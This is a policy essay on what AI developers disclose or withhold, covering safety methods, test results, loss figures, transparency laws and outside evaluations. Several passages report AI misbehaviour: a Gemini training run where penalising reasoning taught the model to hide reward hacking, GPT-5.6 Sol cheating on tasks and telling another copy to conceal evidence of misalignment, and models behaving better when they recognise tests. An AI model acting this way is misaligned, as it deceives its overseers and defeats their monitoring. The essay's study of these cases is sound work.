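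Hiding a model's reasoning may still make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reveal or reconstruct its reasoning, which they would have had little reason to do if the visible answers were just as useful for distillation.

### Secrecy while the model is on sale

Leaving a detail out of a technical report protects it only if customers can't get an adequate substitute from the model. Customers can often get one for post-training details. Even if a developer keeps its worked examples secret, customers can use its model to generate similar ones, and Alpaca's makers bought 52,000 this way for less than $500. Because others can train on a model's outputs (distillation), secrecy about post-training is probably least effective for narrow skills with answers that are easy to check, such as maths and coding.

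Secrecy about pretraining is more effective. An answer from Claude or GPT reveals almost nothing about the learning rate, the data mixture or how the developer kept thousands of chips working together. Even the calculation that recovers a model's width from its outputs gives a rival only one number. Someone who copies the answers gets some of the results of a good pretraining method but doesn't learn the method, so they can't use it to train a better base model.

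A company that distills a leader's model has to start again whenever the leader releases a better one, as MiniMax allegedly did within a day of a new release. But a rival that learns the training method can keep using it, so an efficient pretraining method is worth keeping secret even while the leader sells access to the model, especially from a rival with plenty of chips.

Before a model is released, even its post-training secrets are safe from distillation. In the roughly seven months between GPT-4's pretraining and its release, nobody outside OpenAI could have collected its answers at scale. A developer can extend this protection by using its best model only internally, but then it earns nothing from selling access to that model.

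## Safety methods and test results

Companies that keep their training recipes secret still publish a good deal about safety, including how they train models to behave well and how the models score on tests of dangerous abilities. Rivals might use the safety methods to make their own models more capable, and the test results might help someone who wants to misuse a model. Rivals can also see from the results how far ahead the leaders are.

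### Human feedback as a safety method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addressed the difficulty of writing a reward that captures what people want. A system trained on a badly written reward may learn to do something else.

Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people pick. For two options with scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts

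P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

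OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to guide it. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

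The smaller model had 135 times fewer weights, but this doesn't mean the method was 135 times more efficient. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often failed to do what people asked even when it could have. Human feedback mostly made existing ability easier to use. It lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation until the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training. Still, a company that sells an assistant needs answers that customers prefer, and the paper described an inexpensive method that rivals could use to get them.

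Publication probably transferred less than this suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to show how widely an insight can apply, but how much an adversary would gain from obtaining it early depends on what they would have used instead. Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well at the time and that other developers would have adopted human feedback anyway. Alpaca supports the first point, since its makers got a usable assistant from imitation alone. Christiano helped invent RLHF, so he has an obvious interest in the question.

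OpenAI's closest rivals also had people who already knew the method. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the 2017 paper. Developers without such connections had more to learn from the InstructGPT paper.

The method continued to influence capability long after 2022. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with the same general procedure, replacing most human preferences with automatic checks. Researchers working on backflips in 2017 could not easily have predicted this, so it is hard to judge in advance whether a safety method will later be used to improve capability.

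### Removing hazardous text from training data

Other safety methods give a rival almost no added capability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They left text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data to see whether the model would be safer. This method matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and remove safeguards added late in training.

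The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. A list of terms first flagged documents that might be hazardous, and a classifier then judged those documents more carefully so that harmless biology could stay in. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the total training compute.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology, but the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the models, the protection held up through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the team's measure, it was more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after pretraining. However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering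 with other protections. Their models were also small by 2025 standards.

A rival that copies this filtering method gets a model that knows less about one subject and is otherwise no better. The rival also avoids the expense of testing whether filtering damages the rest of the model. Publishing the design and results therefore helps others make their models safer while transferring very little capability. The exact list of flagged terms is riskier to publish because it could serve as a guide to what experts consider dangerous, and readers don't need it to understand the method.

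A rough test for any safety method is whether a developer with no interest in safety would want it. Such a developer would have adopted human feedback to sell a better product, but would filter out hazardous text only if customers or regulators demanded it.

### The cost of silence about safety training

Shlegeris considers safety training the most important subject on which employees know much more than outsiders. Examples include character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and how developers combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that improves coding or maths. These details could affect how likely a model is to scheme, meaning to pretend to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

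It is uncertain how much outsiders would learn. Some employees Shlegeris knows have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of inside information, while others say it made little difference. Shlegeris also thinks most of what researchers know about this risk doesn't depend on hyperparameters, architectures or the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. If so, a company could give a useful description of its safety training without revealing the settings competitors want most.

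The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. Describing where safety training comes in the training sequence reveals part of that sequence, and the DAPO team's work on R1 shows that competitors study such descriptions closely. But a company can usually report what went wrong in training without giving the recipe.

Anthropic released a little of this information in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote an article about measuring AI progress, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) describes its data in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Four models that went through post-training at about the same time received these scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better:

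| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve as the base model gets larger and stronger. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that better pretraining helps a model learn the right lesson from safety training. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and that intense training can amplify the harm from a mistake in the reward of even one of them. The company has linked some recent alignment failures to faulty environments.

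The evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. Other developers can still use the warning about faulty environments immediately, and it doesn't show them how to build good ones.

### Google's training error

Google disclosed a more specific mistake in October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, its safety report on the model of that name. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) apply to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

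| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

By the end, suspicious terms in the model's reasoning had fallen by 61%, but suspicious features in its solutions had risen by 26%. The penalty had mainly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A developer who tracked the problem only by searching the reasoning for suspicious terms might have concluded that the model was learning to be honest.

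Google also did a comparison run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that gave rewards. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But the figures come from one small run, and the features Google counted suggest hacking but don't prove it.

Other developers could already have known about the danger, because Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Google's account adds that an experienced laboratory can produce it by accident. This gives other developers a reason to check their own training code, which takes hardly any compute.

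Google's figures concern direct pressure on the reasoning. They don't settle Shlegeris's worry about indirect pressure, in which training that rewards or penalises only the final answer also changes the reasoning. But they show how a developer can publish a detailed and useful result about training while giving competitors almost nothing that would help them build a stronger model.

### What a dangerous-capability test reveals

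A published test result can include several things that carry different risks.

| Part of the result | What a malicious user could gain | What other readers could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A hint about which models are most capable | A warning that safeguards may be needed |
| Questions and answers | Specialist knowledge, if the questions contain it | A way to repeat the test |
| How testers prompted or trained the model | A way to get more out of a model they can modify | Confidence that the score isn't too low |
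| Transcripts | The model's actual answers, including any harmful ones | Evidence of how the model succeeds and fails |

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate these parts. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories that researchers normally learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

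The test's scores and the methods for writing and checking its questions are public, but access to the questions is restricted because they and their answers contain practical knowledge that could be misused. A public test is also likely to end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores meaningless. AI developers and other approved testers can still use the test. This form of structured access lets the public learn that a model outperforms specialists without seeing the questions.

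A would-be attacker gains little from the score. It suggests that a chatbot could answer difficult laboratory questions, which a curious person could discover by using one. It doesn't show that an unskilled person could carry out the work, since answering a written question is easier than doing an experiment. But the comparison with experts gives governments and developers a reason to act. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, it is knowledge that helps defenders realise they need a defence.

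Some tests avoid the problem by covering safer subjects. The *WMDP* benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It leaves out the most sensitive material and tests related knowledge that a model with dangerous knowledge would probably also have. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions to test their filtered models. Public substitutes like these measure the danger less directly.

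The account of elicitation, or how testers got the model to perform, is the hardest part to handle. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, and a reader can't judge that without knowing about their methods. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate parts on elicitation, testing by outside organisations, and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly. Yet a complete set of prompts and training settings might help someone improve an open-weight model for harmful work. Developers can reduce this risk by publicly stating how much effort the testers made, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were switched off, while giving the exact settings only to approved reviewers.

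Full transcripts are the riskiest to publish, because a successful answer to a dangerous question may itself be dangerous. Experts can mark the answers privately, and the public report needs only the marks and a general description of common errors.

### Redactions in the 2026 risk reports

Several developers now let outside reviewers see evidence that the public can't. METR's 2026 reviews show what these developers withhold, and the reasons have more to do with rivals than with malicious users.

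In February Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so METR could comment on the redactions as well as the argument. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that it had been asked to comment on, but noted that the section on automated research relied heavily on private evidence. This evidence included internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a staff survey. The public version only summarised it, so a report can apparently withhold a lot of detail without redacting any text.

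METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and had secured the right to say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

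The subject probably explains much of the change. Evidence that a model hides its intentions is useful mainly to people trying to prevent that. Evidence of how much AI speeds up research, and on which tasks, could show a competitor how to organise its own laboratory, so here the facts that matter most for safety are often the ones with the most commercial value.

METR's statement about redactions partly substitutes for the evidence, because readers can see how much they are taking on trust. They couldn't if the omissions were unmarked. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently if they could see it.

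A developer can publish a model's test score without disclosing the method behind it. Anthropic's August risk report gave results for an unreleased system called Model 2, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well a model could replace the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might have kept the model private because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate others. Competitors could learn from the published score that a better AI researcher existed, but not how to make one.

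### What perplexity figures tell rivals

Developers began to disclose more about pretraining in November 2026, also for safety reasons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers agree on limits based on this and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

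Kaplan responded twelve days later with Anthropic's figures. 机器之心 lists them along with scores on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, some of which appear here:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
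| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The last three rows may interest rivals most. Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one, more than the 4.7 points separating Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A competitor that compared itself only with Anthropic's products would have underestimated how far behind it was. After seeing these figures, it could spend more or release its own models sooner, so the figures could speed up a race even though they don't describe any methods.

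Competitors can't judge the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic from their models' losses, because loss depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI used code from its own private codebase. OpenAI's latest public model had a loss of 0.761, compared with Anthropic's 0.237. A common test set would make the figures comparable, which a shared limit may require, but it would also let each company measure its rivals' progress more precisely.

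The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss is more informative than any single value. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as the first evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. This evidence matters to a company deciding whether to use its chips for a larger pretraining run or more reinforcement learning. Like the charts that OpenAI released with o1, it shows that continued progress is possible.

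But the loss curve doesn't show what caused the improvement, which could be more compute, better data or a better architecture. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, narrowed the possibilities when he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10^26 operations, and often far less. 机器之心 reported his statement together with the loss figures. 10^26 operations is only about five times the training compute that the 2023 leaks imply for GPT-4.

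Together, the two disclosures suggest that better methods and data produced much of Anthropic's recent progress. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in capability. This is encouraging for a developer with fewer chips, but it still has to find the methods. Finding them also takes compute, which McCandlish's figure leaves out because it covers only single training runs. Kaplan wrote that compute was perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, and experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it.

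### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection to limits based on loss also shows how little a rival can learn from loss alone. 机器之心 gives these figures for older OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse, largely because of reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. A cap set between their two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

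The same table would have been far more valuable to rivals in September 2024. It shows that o1 gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o without a better base model, so the improvement had to come from later training and longer reasoning before answering. Developers who were then guessing how o1 worked would have known not to look for the answer in pretraining. By late 2026, DeepSeek and others had already published working methods, and the result had lost almost all its competitive value. One simple way for a developer to publish an insight safely is to wait until it has little value to rivals, but researchers who needed it sooner also have to wait.

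Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability progress is not reflected in lower loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the overall open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. A rival that knew only a competitor's loss would similarly be unaware of about half of the competitor's progress.

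The figures may also become less reliable if companies adopt them as limits. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers never see a base model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to real text containing that letter. Less obvious tricks might be harder to spot, so Larsen et al. think auditors may have to read the training algorithms and inspect the data. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, where they could examine such details without publishing them.

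Limits on training would also make secrets more valuable. Larsen and colleagues expect researchers to keep discovering better methods that their company isn't yet allowed to use in a larger run. A leak or theft could then give a developer outside the agreement several unused improvements at once. They still support the proposal, but would prefer a version that also slows the search for new pretraining methods.

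## Partial disclosure in law and practice

A developer can tell a regulator, customer or outside evaluator things it doesn't tell the public, and recent laws rely on this. The European Union asks developers how they built their models but keeps most of the answers confidential. California and New York make developers publish safety information but let them remove trade secrets from it. Outside evaluators may see more sensitive material than these laws require developers to disclose, under contracts that limit what the evaluators can say about it.

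### The EU's documentation form

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have applied since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. By late 2025, according to Wan, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, so they have to show compliance another way.

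Signatories complete the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form is for the AI Office, which supervises these models across the EU, for national authorities, and for downstream developers, who build products on the model. The word counts below are the form's recommended lengths.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, release dates, and any model it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
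| Proof that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model (100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Ways to get the model | Yes | Yes | Those open to them |
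| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Code or data released with the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permitted and intended uses, and suitable products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to integrate the model, with the hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Training stages and techniques (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
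| Types of data and broad kinds of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Subjects, languages and regions in the data (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and other processing of data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for unsuitable data (400 words) and bias (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
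| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy for training, and compute for a sample task | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers must offer downstream developers the parts of this information meant for them, but have to give officials their part only on request. Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for their work at the time. A company could therefore complete the whole form and never send most of it to anyone. Officials who receive any of it must protect trade secrets.

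Downstream developers get very little that would help them train a rival model. For a customer who is also a competitor, the most useful item is probably the account of data processing, but the form asks only for a general description. The DataComp-LM experiments showed that a filter's value depends heavily on the examples used to train it, and a developer could fill 300 words without mentioning any of them.

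Developers don't have to publish any of the form, though the code encourages them to consider it. They must publish a summary of the model's training content, whether or not they have signed the code. The AI Office supplies a template for the summary, and the documentation form uses the same categories of source: public datasets, private datasets from other companies, crawled web pages, users' data, synthetic data, and anything else. Wan expects the summaries to make companies more open about data from 2026 onwards. The summaries may well help copyright holders more than rivals, who gain little from knowing the names of sources.

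### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. It focuses on catastrophic risk and requires developers to disclose almost nothing about how they build their models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

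The fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

| Information | Goes to | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's framework for managing catastrophic risk | Public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions | Public | By the model's release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Public | By the model's release |
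| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | State | Within 15 days |

A developer can comply with the law by publishing a system card that includes the required public information. The law doesn't require the developer to publish a model's architecture, data, compute or training method.

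Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but the developer decides what to remove. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

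The reports that go only to the state cover subjects the public would find hard to learn about otherwise. For example, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests, and only officials who need the assessments can see them. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual totals of incidents. It may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets.

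SB 53 may miss some leading models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has written that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If his figure includes all the training that the law counts, Anthropic doesn't have to publish transparency reports for those models, although it publishes system cards anyway. State officials must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of the models it covers.

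### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's law. It allows redactions on the same grounds and has the same five-year rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. As in California, incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public disclosure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

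New York opened registration in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

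In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which federal officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licence in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

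Officials can test what a model does without learning how the developer trained it, so early access should transfer little capability as long as the weights stay with the company. But the public can't assess how well the framework works. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### What companies disclose and withhold

Before most of these duties applied, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measured what companies chose to disclose. It awarded one point for each of 100 items: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Wan's team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could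 then challenge the results.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer scored 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. Of the companies contacted, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024.

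The scores for particular subjects are more informative than the totals. These are the shares of available points that some of the companies earned:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, contents and availability of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 100% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
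| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI reveal a fair amount about risks and safeguards but almost nothing that would help someone build a model. DeepSeek does nearly the opposite. Readers can test the weights of a DeepSeek model to judge its danger, but the company's own account of the risks is little help.

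None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, and none published enough detail for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final training run or the total cost of the model, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

IBM's score shows that nearly complete disclosure can be good business for some companies, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. IBM sells to businesses that want to know what went into a model, and the model scored was much smaller than frontier developers' best models. The index is also a limited measure of safety, since publishing an organisation chart earns as many points as publishing a set of risk evaluations. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same after 2024, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable.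 Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse in the second year.

### METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators can see material that a company would never publish. For its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's full reasoning text, which it hides from customers. It also told METR about incidents during OpenAI's own use of the model. METR could therefore read the reasoning text without OpenAI making it available to rivals.

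METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
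|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A company that published only one of these figures could have badly misled readers. METR considered none of them robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

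METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour, which included telling another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. It credited OpenAI's monitoring and its policy of not training against the model's reasoning. But METR warned that it might worry more if a later model seemed better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out whether it had.

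OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of the check. METR thinks such checks are reasonable because they let companies share technical details safely. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat its assessment as robust formal oversight. For its later assessment of Anthropic, METR secured the right to say whether its conclusions relied on redacted material, which gives readers more protection.

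### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from talking to a company's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what staff may tell them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

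The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

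Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that gives evaluators confidential information needs rules about who may share what. But if employees think a misjudged message could get them fired, they may tell evaluators only what is clearly permitted, and the evaluators may not realise what they have missed. A written agreement that lists the subjects staff may discuss would reduce this risk for both sides.

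In April, Toner also urged Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. She argued that existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an employee may need to report a danger that no law forbids.

### The trade-secret argument

Companies often told the index team that the information it asked for was a trade secret. Anthropic gave this reason for 27 of the 100 items. Google gave more specific reasons for withholding some items. It said details about training data could help attackers poison that data, which they might do by planting harmful text in a source they knew Google used. It also said that the number of operations used in training, together with the number of weights, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

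The usual formula for training compute shows what Google means. The EU form gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens as sample answers. If both described one model, a rival could calculate its size:

N = C / (6 × D) = 2.4 × 10^25 / (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 267 billion weights

The rival would then know that the developer had used about 56 tokens per weight, the sort of information that made the Chinchilla paper valuable. Because the EU form rounds its figures, a national authority would learn only that the model had 100 to 500 billion weights and was trained on about 2 × 10^13 tokens. The ratio could then be anywhere from 40 to 200 tokens per weight.

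Google's argument therefore holds against publishing several exact figures together but is weaker against publishing only one. The ratio is also less useful than it was in 2022, because developers of open models publish their own ratios. Google adds that the figures might help people find security flaws through reverse engineering, but it is hard to see how an attacker who trains no large models could use them.

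In her Senate testimony, Toner accepted that Congress should not force companies to reveal information that would damage their competitiveness. But she said that concerns about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" to withhold what governments and the public need to understand and reduce risks. She listed five kinds of information worth sharing:

- results of tests of a model's abilities and risks
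- the goals and rules that the developer trains the model to follow
- the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient
- how much the company uses AI internally, especially to automate AI research
- whistleblowers' reports

Toner points out that this list hardly overlaps with the secrets that help competitors most, such as architectures, training recipes and datasets. She also notes that spies can already steal sensitive information from the companies themselves. Giving it to a regulator only adds to that existing risk, by an amount that depends on where the regulator keeps it.

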